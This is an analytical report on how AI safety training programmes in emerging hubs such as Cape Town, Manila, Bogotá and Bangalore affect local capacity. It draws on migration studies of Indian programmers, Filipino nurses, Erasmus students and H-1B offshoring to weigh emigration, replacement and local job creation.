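A programme that aims at jobs abroad can take the strongest applicants, since the people most likely to impress a London employer are also the most willing to move there. A programme that aims at local work has to weigh applicants' ability against their likelihood of staying. Suppose its strongest applicants stay at the rate of the top 100 exam takers (38%) and the others at the rate of those ranked below them (67%). One of the strongest applicants would then have to contribute about 1.8 times as much as one of the others, if both stayed, to offer the home city the same expected benefit.

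In research, a few people often produce most of the important results, so a hub with one excellent scientist may do better than a hub with two competent ones. But a fellowship's application form is a much cruder test than the IIT entrance exam, and the gap in ability between the tenth-ranked and the twentieth-ranked applicant is probably small.

Accepting weaker candidates might lower quality without keeping anyone extra, however, because exam takers ranked around 500 emigrated at about the same rate as those ranked around 2,000. Organisers would do better to set a minimum standard and then use other criteria to choose among those who meet it.

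A fellow who would have left anyway still takes a training place that somebody more likely to stay could have used. This is a serious loss for the home city because most emerging hubs have few mentors.

One alternative is to give weight to local ties. The Pacific survey supports this for return, and the exam study tested for a link between family duties and staying. But ties are hard to measure, and when places are scarce, applicants who read the criteria will say they want to stay. Past choices, such as returning from a degree abroad or turning down a job there, are better evidence. Asking about parents, partners or children would be intrusive and would favour people whose obligations leave them little choice. Selecting for ties could also favour cautious people, who may be less suited to founding the first organisation in their city.

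Another option is to recruit mid-career people who already have a post at a local university, regulator or company. Unlike many new graduates in Buenos Aires or Nairobi, they have somewhere to use what they learn. Many have also passed the age at which emigration is easiest. In the exam study, most people left for graduate school. Khanna (2025), in *From Asia, With Skills*, explains that this route is so open because American student visas have no cap and need no petition from an employer, and graduates in technical subjects can then work for three years. In 2010, about 35% of IT workers aged 25 to 34 from abroad had first entered the country as students. A fellowship for final-year undergraduates therefore reaches people just as this route opens to them. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, which may make work visas harder to get and would then make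 studying an even more important way in.

Most people at the firm that Clemens studied came back too. A typical project abroad lasted 6 to 15 months, and few employees stayed for the three years that an H-1B initially allows. They had jobs waiting in India, but their visas also depended on the firm, so this is only suggestive evidence that a job at home brings people back.

Mid-career participants are more expensive. A lecturer or civil servant can seldom leave work for three months on a stipend as small as ILINA's in 2024, so a programme has to replace a salary or teach in the evenings. They may find it harder than recent graduates to move into technical research, and those who return to a ministry may spend only a few hours a week on AI safety. Their employers also decide what they work on. These drawbacks seem acceptable for policy and for studying how people use AI locally, but may not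 be for interpretability research.

Exchange needs both someone abroad with access to mentors and computing power, and someone at home who can use their help. A cohort chosen by a single rule will tend to supply only one of these. An organiser could reserve perhaps half the places for people with local posts, fill the rest on merit alone, and pair the two groups on projects from the start.

Where applicants live now also matters. The Cape Town fellowship's wide search probably raised its standard, but fellows from Zurich or São Paulo may go home afterwards for family reasons, as Pacific students did. Cape Town would then lose them just as it would if they moved to London.

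## Whether those who leave are replaced: Indian programmers and Filipino nurses

Some participants will leave however carefully organisers choose them, and the effect on local capacity depends on whether more people train in response. India and the Philippines are the best-documented cases in which many more people trained than left. In both countries, a change in American visa rules caused the increase in training.

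A place that loses a share q of the people it trains can keep its numbers up only by training 1 / (1 − q) times as many. This is the replacement condition. Two things limit how many it can train: the number of suitable people who want the training (A) and the number of places (K). The number trained (T) is whichever is smaller:

T = min(A, K).

A better chance of a job abroad raises the number of applicants (A). If colleges have empty seats or can add them, the number of people trained (T) rises too. If applicants already outnumber places, T stays at the number of places (K), and each departure leaves the city one trained person short. The next cohort doesn't replace those who leave, because it would have been trained anyway.

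### How a capped visa produced more Indian programmers

*The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (Khanna and Morales 2024) traces India's software industry partly to American immigration law. In the 1990s American firms wanted far more programmers than they could find at home. The H-1B visa let them hire abroad, but Congress had capped it at 65,000 a year, and by the middle of the decade demand exceeded the cap. At the turn of the century the American IT industry employed one Indian-born migrant for every two IT workers in India. An Indian student could therefore see a realistic, though uncertain, chance of earning a much higher salary.

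Students responded by choosing engineering and computing, and colleges added degrees in both. Many graduates never got a visa, and others came back after working in the United States for the three to six years their visas allowed. Indian software firms hired both groups and sold mostly to foreign customers, and by the mid-2000s India had overtaken the United States in software exports. In a brief for the Hoover Institution, Khanna stresses that the surge in technical education began before India's IT industry had fully developed, so jobs at home are unlikely to have started it.

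To test this, Khanna and Morales used changes in the cap, which Congress raised in steps between 1998 and 2001 and let fall in 2004. Indian students had no influence over those decisions. The cap mattered more to students at colleges with many alumni in the United States, because employers there know those colleges better. Khanna and Morales therefore compared enrolment in different subjects at different colleges. They collected exam records from 437 colleges for 2000 to 2010, digitising the older ones from government reports, and used LinkedIn profiles to count how many earlier graduates of each subject at each college had gone to the United States.

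When the cap doubled, enrolment grew about 9% more in subjects whose links to the United States were one standard deviation stronger. The number of students passing their exams grew by a similar amount, so the extra students were not just enrolling and failing. The comparison controls for each college's growth in each year and for changes in demand for each subject in each state, so a local boom in computing cannot explain the result.

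In India's national sample survey, a 10% rise in the total American earnings of migrants from a given state and occupation also raised employment in that occupation at home by about 5.6%. The effect was larger among people under 40 and unclear among older people, as one would expect if the prospect of emigrating shapes people's choices early on. The evidence on jobs is less solid than the evidence on enrolment. In work histories from LinkedIn, doubling the cap raised employment among recent graduates by only about 1% more for each standard deviation of exposure. In the survey, changes in the cap also predict migrants' earnings rather weakly under the strictest controls.

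### What the simulations add

These comparisons show that well-connected colleges and states grew faster than others, but not how much India gained as a whole, since students at poorly connected colleges may have responded too. To estimate India's total gain, Khanna and Morales built a model of both economies in which students choose a subject and workers choose an occupation based on what they expect to earn in each country. Firms in each country hire them, and the countries trade software and other goods.

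They then simulated a world in which half as many Indians had migrated on H-1B visas in every period from 1995. Compared with that world, the actual one had over 260,000 more Indian computer scientists in the United States by 2010 and over 513,000 more in India, or about two more in India for each additional one in the United States.

The researchers also reran the model with parts of it switched off. The table gives the effect of the higher level of migration on India in 2010.

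| Version of the model | Computer scientists in India | Indian IT output |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | +42% | +25% |
| Indians cannot change subject or occupation in response | −10% | −10% |
| Indians respond to the prospect, but nobody leaves | +46% | +26% |
| Emigrants never return | +19% | +12% |

If nobody had changed their plans, emigration would have shrunk the workforce by about a tenth. Instead, enough additional people trained to turn that loss into a large gain. Without return migration, the gain would have been less than half as large.

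The model predicts that a 10% rise in migrants' American earnings raises employment at home by 5.9%, close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured but did not use to build it. But its totals depend on assumptions that nobody can check directly. It assumes that any Indian programmer offered a visa will take it, and that people correctly foresee future wages and caps and are unsure only whether they will get a visa themselves. *How the American Dream Led to India's IT Boom* (Khanna and Morales, 2017), which summarised an earlier version, put the gain in Indian IT output at 5% and found that American IT output shrank. In the latest version, the Indian gain is 25% and American output grows slightly.

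Whether Indians were better off is even less certain. In the main version, average welfare in India rises by 0.07%. That gain depends on programmers making the whole industry more inventive, an effect the researchers estimated from American patents. If the effect is less than half as strong in India, or absent, India ends up slightly worse off, because too many people have trained for jobs they could not get abroad. Even then, its IT output rises by 15 to 19%. Wages for computer scientists in India also fell by 12% because they faced more competition.

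There is good evidence that the prospect of a visa led more people in India to train, but the figure of two at home for every one abroad is much less certain.

### Nine new licences for each nurse who left

The evidence from the Philippines relies less on a model. In 2000 the US Congress allowed unused visas to go to people from countries that had reached their quotas, and released about 130,000 visas left over from earlier years. In 2005 it set aside another 50,000 for occupations short of workers, such as nursing. Nurses could earn about 13 times as much in the United States as a college graduate earned in the Philippines, and could bring their families. The number of nurses leaving for America rose from 1,207 in 1999 to 7,323 in 2006. By February 2007 applicants had claimed all the spare visas, and the number of nurses leaving fell suddenly to about 2,000. A former Philippine health secretary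 had warned that the country would be "bled dry of nurses".

Abarcar and Theoharides (2021), in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*, found the opposite. Nurses tend to follow relatives and neighbours abroad, so the new visas mattered most in provinces that already sent many nurses to the United States. Using government records of departures, enrolment, graduations and licensing exams, they compared provinces above and below the median rate of nurse emigration in 1990. Nursing enrolment followed similar trends in both groups until 2000, then rose much faster in the high-emigration provinces, where it more than doubled before falling back after 2007. Graduations followed the same path about four years later, the length of the degree. Because the rise and the fall both match changes in American law, they are hard to attribute to anything else.

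In an average high-emigration province, the change sent 32 more nurses abroad each year. It also produced 666 more nursing graduates, of whom about 294 passed the licensing exam. That is roughly 21 graduates and nine licences for each extra emigrant. New licences also outnumbered departures to the United States nationally. Batista and colleagues report that 26,835 nurses left for the United States between 2000 and 2006, while 113,775 gained a licence. These totals are a cruder guide because they include people who would have left or trained anyway.

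This was possible mainly because existing private colleges added nursing programmes. Private institutions ran 85% of all nursing programmes, and hardly any new institutions opened to offer them. Enrolment rose little or not at all in provinces with fewer private colleges that did not already teach nursing. The growth in the number of programmes is the study's least robust result, since it shrinks or loses statistical significance under several alternative controls. Abarcar and Theoharides doubt that countries with weaker college systems, such as some in sub-Saharan Africa, could expand nursing education as readily.

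About 58% of candidates passed the licensing exam before the change, but only 38% of the additional candidates did. The researchers cannot tell whether the new programmes were worse or the additional students weaker. Most of these students had switched from other subjects, and total college enrolment hardly changed, although more students finished their degrees.

It is also unclear how well the nurses who stayed fared. Census data suggest that the number of nurses working in the Philippines rose by 83%, but hospitals and clinics had not expanded much. The government put 20,000 nurses into a temporary scheme in rural clinics and hospitals. Some graduates paid hospitals for the chance to work as "volunteers", others went to call centres, and an unknown number had no job.

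### What the two countries had in common

India and the Philippines both met the usual conditions for brain gain: much higher pay abroad, no certainty of getting there, and colleges that could take more students. But employers in India could make more use of the new skills because software firms, unlike Philippine hospitals, could sell to the whole world.

The numbers can grow without those employers, as the Philippine case shows, but much of the benefit cannot.

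### Interest in AI safety training

AI safety programmes in emerging hubs attract more applicants than they can take. The Cape Town fellowship accepted about one applicant in a hundred, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. In Manila, WhiteBox Research accepted 13 of the 53 applicants for its first course, according to Brian Tan, a co-founder. In June 2026 Apart Research ran a weekend research sprint with 17 physical sites across Latin America, Africa and Asia. In Bogotá, 179 people applied for roughly 40 places, according to the local organiser's *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*.

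None of these ratios is a clean measure of local interest. Cape Town recruited worldwide and offered $3,000 a month with accommodation, so many applicants had probably never planned to live there. *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a listing for the programme, said at least 30% of fellows would be South African. Manila's organisers aimed for 50 applicants and 12 participants and reached both numbers after about a month of marketing, which suggests a modest pool. In Bogotá the organiser accepted about 60 people to allow for dropouts, but only 33 came, fewer than the planned 40, although roughly 120 other applicants had received no offer. National elections that Sunday probably reduced attendance.

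Mexico had no such queue. AI Safety México ran two sites for the same sprint, where 106 people registered and 65 took part. None of them had done AI safety research before, and the organisers don't mention turning anyone away.

Applicants can be good enough to fill extra places, though. Most of the people in Bogotá were new to AI safety research, yet four of the site's 11 projects ranked in the top tenth of the 216 that judges scored, compared with about one expected by chance. The organiser had selected for preparation by asking applicants what problem they would work on and how they would start. At the Mexican sites, only one of 19 projects reached the top fifth. A weekend's work is weak evidence of who could become a researcher, but the Bogotá result suggests that some of the people an organiser turns away are suitable.

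Indian and Filipino students chose four-year degrees in response to visa rules, a much larger commitment than applying for a free weekend. Technical AI safety mostly draws on computer science graduates, whom many countries already produce in large numbers for ordinary software jobs. The prospect of a career abroad in AI safety may therefore create few new programmers. It could persuade existing ones to specialise, but they need a place on a course or with a mentor.

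### Places, mentors and money

An extra student brings a private nursing college more fees, whereas an extra fellow adds to an AI safety fellowship's costs. The Manila course is free, according to its appeal on Manifund, and Cape Town pays its fellows. More applicants therefore bring in no money to train more people, and the number of places grows when a grant-maker decides to pay for them. When the Cape Town organisers were raising money, the Cooperative AI Foundation had pledged $100,000 on condition that they raise another $35,000, according to Manifund, although the organisers expected the foundation to waive the condition.

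The number of places has grown in this way. PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships in AI safety, is holding another funded programme in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, open to applicants from every country. The Manila programme got funding for a second cohort. But this growth depends on funders' budgets and priorities, so it may not match the number of people who leave.

Replacing fellows who leave raises the cost of each one who stays. At Cape Town's cost of about $20,500 a fellow, each person who stays costs about $25,600 if a fifth leave and $41,000 if half do. A funder who wants ten people to stay and expects half to leave would have to pay for 20.

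Besides money, a hub needs experienced mentors, who can be hard to find. In spring 2024 Tan was still looking for two to four of them for the research phase of the Manila course, which began that June. Each would spend about 45 minutes a week on a video call with one or two fellows. With the phase's ten fellows in pairs, this came to less than four hours a week in total, so the difficulty was presumably finding people with the right experience who would agree to do it. Because mentors can work from anywhere, a hub can grow without senior people of its own, but it will then rely on busy people abroad who can stop at any time.

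According to *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, the site cost only $104 per participant and was limited by the organiser's time rather than by talent or money. The organiser ran it on nights and weekends around a full-time job. The post asks for funding to do the work full-time, which gives the organiser a reason to describe the problem this way, and a salary would itself take money. The explanation is still plausible, because someone has to answer applicants and keep people working together after the event, and volunteers can do only so much of that.

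Departures can reduce the number of training places as well as fail to increase it. If an alumnus who could have supervised two newcomers a year moves to London and stops helping, the city also loses two training places a year, whereas a nursing college that loses a graduate loses little teaching capacity. Training a replacement who can supervise others also takes longer than a four-year nursing degree, and a small hub may have nobody close to that level.

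Departures might lead to more training places if funders treat a fellow's job at a well-known laboratory as proof that a programme works and pay for a larger cohort next time. The number of places would then at least respond to demand abroad, as it did in the Philippines. But this growth would depend on a handful of grant-makers, and they would be rewarding programmes for sending people away.

### Who stays, and what they do

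In India and the Philippines, visa rules held back many people whom employers abroad would have hired. At one large software firm, Clemens found that the H-1B lottery left behind people as able as those it let through. Visas stop some people in AI safety too, but at the moment the main limit on leaving is the small number of jobs, which employers give to the strongest candidates. Those who stay are therefore more likely to be people employers turned down, so a hub can stay the same size while losing most of its best people.

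Khanna and Morales allowed for some of this by assuming that more able programmers were more likely to migrate, and still found that India's workforce grew. An industry that needs hundreds of thousands of programmers can absorb such a loss more easily than a group of ten researchers can.

The work done by those who stay matters just as much. Emerging hubs have so few AI safety employers that many will take ordinary software jobs. Kyle Reynoso, who taught part-time on the Manila course, had a day job as a machine learning engineer for an Australian start-up. Such a job pays well and keeps a skilled person in the Philippines, but it contributes little to AI safety.

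To measure local capacity, q should therefore include people who stay in the city but leave the field. If three of ten fellows emigrate and four take ordinary software jobs, only three are still doing AI safety work at home, and a programme that wanted to keep ten would have to train about 33. Preventing all three from emigrating would leave at most six in the field locally, because some of them might not find AI safety work there either.

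### What would show that replacement is happening

Emerging hubs currently appear to have more interested people than training places and more trained people than jobs, so a departure is unlikely to set off the kind of response that occurred in India and the Philippines. The evidence comes from a few programmes in their first years and was mostly reported by organisers who were also raising money. Several findings would count against this conclusion.

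Researchers could copy the design of the two migration studies to study AI safety. AI safety organisations more than doubled their staff between 2022 and 2025. If that growth encourages people to train, enrolment in relevant courses and applications to local programmes should have risen faster at universities with alumni working in the field abroad than at similar universities without them. A sudden change in visa rules or hiring would make the comparison clearer. Because there are so few alumni so far, any effect may be too small to detect for some years.

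Programmes could collect simpler evidence themselves. They could record how many rejected applicants met the admission standard, and later check how those admitted on a second attempt performed. If very few rejected applicants met the standard, good applicants are scarcer than places, and a visible success abroad might help by attracting more of them. If many did, a funder could replace the people who leave, at least in number, just by paying for more places and mentors.

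The clearest sign that those who leave will be replaced would be universities or private colleges opening AI safety courses that students pay for themselves, because the number of places could then grow without grants, as it did in nursing.

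## Choosing where to train: at home, in a third country or in an established centre

A programme that flies people to London or Berkeley may cause some of them to emigrate, and their home hub then struggles to replace them. Fellows who spend three months in an established centre meet employers, make friends and learn how to live there. But people who already want to live abroad are the most likely to apply for training abroad, so a high emigration rate among them doesn't show that the training changed anyone's plans. Two studies of European students found ways to address this problem.

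### How studying abroad affects later moves

Erasmus, a European exchange scheme launched in 1987, lets students spend up to a year at a university in another European country and then finish their degree at home. It spread unevenly, because a department usually joined when one of its professors happened to know colleagues abroad. For example, Munich's two large universities are similar in quality but introduced exchanges in the same subjects in different years. In *Studying Abroad and the Effect on International Labour Market Mobility*, Parey and Waldinger (2009) used these accidental differences in timing as a natural experiment. They counted the exchange places in each subject at every German university and linked the counts to surveys of five groups of graduates between 1989 and 2005.

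Students whose department took part in the scheme were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to study abroad and about 0.6 points more likely to work abroad later. If the exchanges explain all of the second difference, going on one raised the chance of working abroad by 0.6 / 2.5, or about 24 points, among students who went only because the scheme existed. A more precise measure, the number of exchange places per student, gives 12 points, and Parey and Waldinger settle on about 15. This is a large effect, since only 3% of all the graduates were working abroad. It was about the same five years after graduation as after one.

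A plain comparison of graduates who had and had not studied abroad gives a gap of only 6.5 points. This is odd, because students who were already keen to travel should make that gap too large. Parey and Waldinger suggest that the scheme drew in students on whom a stay abroad had more effect than on those who would have gone anyway. Chance could also explain the difference between the two figures. The estimate was highest, at 34 points, for students with little money and less educated parents, though that group was small. The study fairly well rules out that the departments that joined were simply becoming more international in every way, because joining had no effect on how many students went to the United States or elsewhere outside Europe.

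The Dutch study covers a more select group. From 1997 the Netherlands offered outstanding graduates up to €18,151 for a year of study or research abroad. A committee ranked the applicants, all of whom already had an offer from a foreign institution, and funded about 40 a year. Oosterbeek and Webbink, in *Assessing the returns to studying abroad*, compared applicants who just won a grant with those who just missed one. Winning added seven to nine months of study abroad, and this extra time raised the chance of living abroad at the time of the survey by 30 to 39 percentage points. Here too the plain comparison gave a smaller figure, 15 to 18 points.

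This result is much shakier than the German one. David McKenzie, reviewing both studies in the World Bank's *The impact of studying abroad*, points out that only 25 people in the Dutch sample fell just below the cut-off and 51 just above it. Parey and Waldinger note that some of the Dutch graduates living abroad may still have been studying there, whereas the German students had all come home to finish their degrees. In both studies, people who had emigrated may be harder to count, since only about a quarter of the German graduates and half of the Dutch applicants replied, and people who have moved are often the hardest to trace.

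The German surveys also give some idea of why people leave again. Graduates working abroad tended to return to the country where they had studied. Half of those who had studied in France were working there, as were 48% of those who had studied in Spain. Former exchange students were more likely than other graduates abroad to say they had moved out of interest in foreign cultures or to be with a partner. Better career prospects also mattered more to them. These answers come from one group of graduates and can't establish cause, but they suggest that private life matters alongside contacts and language.

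### What the European results imply for emerging hubs

Germany and the Netherlands are rich countries whose citizens can work across the European Union without a visa, and a German who goes home after training abroad has plenty of employers to choose from. Someone from Kenya who trains in London usually needs new permission to stay, which could make the effect of training abroad on emigration smaller. But they also face a far wider pay gap and have little AI safety work to go back to, which could make the effect larger.

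Training abroad can also increase emigration less where most people would leave anyway. If 62% of a group would emigrate without it, as among the top 100 scorers in the Indian exam, training abroad can raise that share by at most 38 percentage points. A fellowship of ten weeks or three months is also shorter than the typical stay in either study.

The effect probably has the same direction in AI safety, but its size is a guess. If it were 15 percentage points, training a cohort of ten abroad would mean the home city lost one or two people it would otherwise have kept. At 35 points, it would lose three or four. Even the smaller loss matters in a group that may contain only a handful of future supervisors, though it matters much less to an organiser who wants people to take jobs abroad.

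### From Bangalore to placements abroad

Axiom Futures, an Indian group that the fellowship organisation Impact Academy helped to start, tried training at home. Its two-month Summer Pilot Fellowship opened in June 2024. Students and working professionals did full-time AI safety research, with a stipend, housing and an office in Bangalore. Their mentors came from institutions elsewhere. The researchers on the group's page included a doctoral student at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, who also advised FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Another, an IIT Bombay graduate, worked for FAR.AI while managing research for Axiom Futures.

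The pilot also paid for a week in London. That is enough time to meet potential employers but hardly enough to build a personal life there, so the trip offers some professional contact without most of the private reasons for moving that the German graduates gave. Whether this lowers emigration depends on which matters more, professional contact or private reasons, and the European studies don't separate them.

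That summer the group also ran an eight-to-ten-week online careers course. According to Axiom Futures' *Announcing open applications for the AI Safety Careers Course India 2024!*, it was mainly for Indians, including those living, studying or working abroad. The course could therefore introduce people in Bangalore to Indians already in the established centres at almost no cost.

Instead of repeating the Bangalore fellowship, Impact Academy then advertised a Global AI Safety Fellowship that would place people in existing organisations for three to six months. People anywhere could apply until the end of 2024. Impact Academy's *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!* lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, FAR.AI, the London company Conjecture and the British government's AI safety institute among the partners. A listing on andpurpose.world, *Call for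 Grant Applications*, adds Mila in Canada.

Impact Academy wanted skilled programmers with a strong background in machine learning, though it encouraged people who didn't meet every criterion to apply. It offered $2,000 for each successful referral. Fellows who did well would have "reliable opportunities" to stay on full-time with their hosts, so emigration was part of the offer. That makes sense if the aim is jobs abroad. Each fellow agreed a starting date with the host, so there was no cohort in the usual sense and fellows from the same city had little reason to meet. An organiser hoping to build a group in Bangalore would gain almost nothing from this design unless fellows came back.

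### Cape Town as a third country

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, held from January to April 2026, trained people in a country that was foreign to most of them but was not an established centre. Its ten fellows came from eight countries. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme, with funding, research direction and mentors from the Cooperative AI Foundation and institutional support from the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative. It was modelled on similar fellowships that PIBBSS had run since 2022.

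In their Manifund appeal, the organisers said they wanted to build a local community in Cape Town, offer a cheaper alternative to British and American hubs, and host researchers who face restrictive visa rules. The visa aim can succeed even if nobody settles in Cape Town. If a researcher from Sudan spends three productive months there and then finds a post in Europe, the fellowship has solved that person's visa problem and the local community has gained a contact.

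The budget was about $20,500 a fellow, and much of it would have been similar anywhere. Stipends took 46%, accommodation 10%, and the salaries of research managers, who kept projects on track between meetings with mentors, 9%. Travel took 5%, about $1,000, so recruiting from around the world added little to the cost. A contingency reserve and the fee for an organisation to handle the money took another 14%. The organisers had funding for six fellows and sought enough for 12 to 15, because they thought a smaller group would form too thin a network.

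The fellows produced research of some substance for three months' work. One pair built a tool to test whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views when deliberating on their behalf, and another fellow designed a benchmark for when an agent should share private information. The Cooperative AI Foundation described these projects in its June 2026 announcement of the programme's end, which links to an impact report but doesn't itself list the fellows' next jobs or countries. Two months after the programme ended, it is also too early to tell where they have settled.

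Cape Town continues to host training programmes. The PIBBSS programme that began there in November was planned for about 20 researchers and followed a summer programme in London. Singapore has also hosted fellows, and SASH paid for their travel and housing.

### Visas and the case for a fellowship in India

People who want a large programme in India usually model it on MATS, the research fellowship in Berkeley and London. They argue that many capable researchers in Asia can't attend the existing fellowships because they can't get a visa, or can't get one in time. A programme in India would remove that barrier for Indians, who are probably the largest group affected.

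If the jobs are in London, a fellow who first trains in another new place has to leave friends behind twice instead of once, and lasting friendships depend a good deal on living near each other. This seems a strong objection to a year-long programme but a weak one to a fellowship of two or three months, since most people can keep up a home and a social life while away for that long. It is also a weak argument for London over Bangalore, because India is so large that most Indian fellows would have to move to another city for a programme anywhere in the country.

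A more serious worry is that training in India only delays emigration. Someone who can't get a visa for a ten-week fellowship may struggle to get one for a job, and someone who can will leave a few months later than otherwise. But few organisations will go to the trouble of sponsoring a stranger, and a fellowship can make them more willing, because their staff have supervised the fellow's research for two months and know how good it is. A home programme could therefore increase emigration by making it possible for people who previously couldn't get visas.

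How much emigration hurts the home city depends on what the emigrants would have done without the training. If a trainee would otherwise have written ordinary software in Bangalore, the city loses a programmer but no AI safety capacity, and local researchers may gain a colleague abroad. Delaying departure also has some value, because a fellow who stays for two years before leaving can teach two more cohorts if somebody pays for the time.

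India has its own visa rules, so a fellowship there helps Indians much more than it helps Kenyans or Filipinos. An organiser who mainly wants to reach people shut out of Britain and America would do better to pick a country that admits most nationalities easily. This may have helped draw the earlier fellowship at ITAM to Mexico City. It would also explain why the debate about an Indian programme has not led to agreement on India.

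Training in a third country doesn't remove the problem. Foreign fellows in Cape Town needed visitor visas, which the organisers would help to extend but not sponsor, according to *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. PIBBSS offers letters supporting short-stay applications. A visitor's permission to stay expires soon after the programme ends, so foreign fellows leave unless a local employer helps them stay. The Cape Town listing did mention possible later posts at the university.

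Placements abroad were the most exposed to visa problems. Impact Academy told applicants that anyone whose visa was late could work from shared offices in "global AI safety hubs", but didn't name the hubs. An office in London might help a fellow whose American visa is delayed, but not one waiting for a British visa. Organisers in established centres know that visa problems put people off. MATS's autumn 2026 call offered immigration support for its Berkeley office, and ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, England, includes visa support alongside a £10,000 stipend. This support gets more people through the application process, but it can't overturn a refusal.

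### Mentors, cost and local ties

Fellows don't have to leave home to get well-known mentors. Cape Town's came from Google DeepMind, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Toronto, among others, and the Bangalore pilot found some too. But a fellow in a hub misses what happens outside the weekly call, such as hearing about a vacancy over lunch or being on hand when a team needs someone quickly. A placement in a host's office offers those opportunities every day for months, so it is probably the best design for getting a fellow hired. For the same reason, it is the design most likely to lead to emigration.

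Costs are harder to compare than the organisers' talk of cheaper hubs implies, because the programmes buy different things.

| Fellowship | Length | Stipend | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town, 2026 | Three months | $3,000 a month | About $400 a fellow in the planned budget |
| SASH, Singapore | Eleven weeks | S$5,000 a month | Up to $30,000 a project |
| MATS, Berkeley and London | Ten weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |

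The stipend and computing allowance at MATS total roughly $30,000 over ten weeks, before housing, meals or staff, which is well above Cape Town's whole budget for a fellow. But computing accounts for more than half of that, and a researcher can rent the same machines over the internet from either place. Cape Town's fellows also got computing power from Lambda, a cloud company, so they used more than the $400 planned for computing. The stipends differ by only about $2,500 a fellow. Bay Area rents and salaries must widen the gap, though by how much is unclear. An organiser who moves to a cheaper city and also cuts the computing budget saves money partly by offering less.

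The designs differ most in the ties that fellows form. During the Cape Town programme, several fellows presented their work at Stellenbosch University, in a March 2026 workshop held by the university's Policy Innovation Lab and AI Safety South Africa. Researchers from the university also presented, including one who studies how to adapt AI models to African settings by examining their internal workings. More than 80 people came to the closing event at the University of Cape Town. Fellows on separate placements in Berkeley and London would have met none of these people.

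The fellowship's staff are more likely to be a lasting gain for the hub than an afternoon workshop or the visitors, most of whom went home. Claude Formanek, a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town, worked as a research manager on the fellowship and gained experience in guiding other people's research that few jobs in the city could have given him. Training at home or in a third country can strengthen a hub this way even if every fellow leaves, as long as the organisers hire managers locally and keep them between cohorts. A placement abroad gives that experience to staff in London or Berkeley, who already have plenty of it.

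For an organiser who wants fellows to work locally afterwards, a fellowship at home with outside mentors and a short trip abroad looks like the safest choice, though the evidence for it is indirect. The third-country model suits exchange, but the programme has to reserve a share of places for local people. Cape Town's first programme promised at least 30% of its places to South Africans. The call for the PIBBSS fellowship now under way there sets no such minimum. The fellowship is aimed mainly at doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from any country, and the call advertises that past fellows went on to jobs outside Cape Town, at Anthropic, Oxford, Harvard and the British AI institute.

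## Creating jobs that keep trained people

Wherever a fellowship takes place, people who want to stay both in their home city and in AI safety need somebody there to pay them. How many can stay depends on the number of vacancies:

vacancies a year = posts × share of posts that fall vacant each year + new posts.

Suppose a programme trains ten people a year and five of them want AI safety work at home. If people keep a job for four years on average, about a quarter of posts fall vacant each year, so a hub that isn't growing needs 20 posts to take in those five. A hub with four posts can take in only one a year. The other four will emigrate, take ordinary software jobs or live on short grants, and better training may only make them more attractive to employers abroad.

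India's software firms could keep adding jobs because foreign customers paid for the work. AI safety research has few paying customers, so a government, university, charity or AI company usually has to fund it.

### Industry before returnees

Many governments have hoped that people who studied or worked in the United States would come home and start a technology industry. In 2012, Martin Kenney, Dan Breznitz and Michael Murphree tested this idea on Taiwan, China and India, whose computing and communications industries emerged in the 1980s and 1990s. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Hoping to Create Your Own Silicon Valley?* (2013), they listed the major firms from each industry's earliest years and found that very few of the founders had studied or worked in the United States. Most returnee entrepreneurs came back only after local founders, multinational companies and government policy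 had created an industry, which the returnees then helped expand.

Taiwan set up ITRI, a public research institute, and encouraged local firms to become suppliers to companies abroad. China gave its firms tax exemptions and set technical standards for the industry, while India cut tariffs and red tape. Taiwan and China in particular also pushed local firms and multinationals to form partnerships so that the local firms would learn the technology. All three governments began encouraging expatriates to return only once the industry was succeeding.

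Kenney and colleagues chose three countries that succeeded. Others may have tried similar policies and failed, so the study can't show that an institute or a tax break is enough. It is better evidence about the order of events, because if returnees were essential at the start, they should appear among the early founders. But the study would miss a returnee who joined an early firm as its chief engineer, or an emigrant who advised one from California.

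For AI safety, this counts against sending fellows to London and waiting for them to come home and build something. An organiser who wants them to return probably needs a local employer in place first, even a small one.

Paid testing might be the nearest equivalent to Taiwan's supply contracts. Developers need to know how their models behave in Portuguese or Swahili, and a group in Goiás or Nairobi could sell them those tests. The business would be modest, but its income would come from customers, so the jobs would not end when a grant did.

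### When employers can't get visas

Employers sometimes move jobs to where workers live. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) links H-1B records to data on American multinationals and the companies they own abroad.

NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) describes the two ways she measured the effect. The first used the 2004 drop in the visa cap. Firms that had relied heavily on H-1B workers before the drop then increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than firms that had relied on them less. This comparison could be misleading if the heavy users were already expanding abroad faster for other reasons.

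The second used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, which Clemens also studied. Glennon measured how far the number of visas each firm received fell short of the number it applied for. Luck partly determined this shortfall, so the same doubt applies less here. Firms with larger shortfalls were more likely to open new affiliates and hired more people at existing ones.

On average, a firm hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa refusal. The most international firms hired 0.9, so they replaced nearly all the workers they couldn't bring in. Research-intensive jobs were the most affected. The new jobs went mainly to China, India and Canada. Many of the workers firms could no longer bring in came from China and India, while Canada was close and had looser rules for skilled immigrants. Microsoft, for example, moved more activity to Vancouver, three hours from its headquarters.

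If the average holds, 100 visa refusals create about 40 jobs abroad. Some of those jobs are in Vancouver rather than Bangalore, and they don't necessarily go to the people who were refused.

AI safety employers are probably less likely than the average multinational to respond in this way. Many are non-profits with at most a few dozen staff and no foreign office to expand. They can hire a candidate who was refused a visa to work remotely, which keeps that person in Nairobi or Manila and in the field. But a lone remote employee has no senior colleague nearby and usually no power to hire, so the next graduate in the city is no better off. A hub gains an anchor employer only when an organization abroad moves a team there or lets a remote employee build one.

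### The $100,000 visa fee

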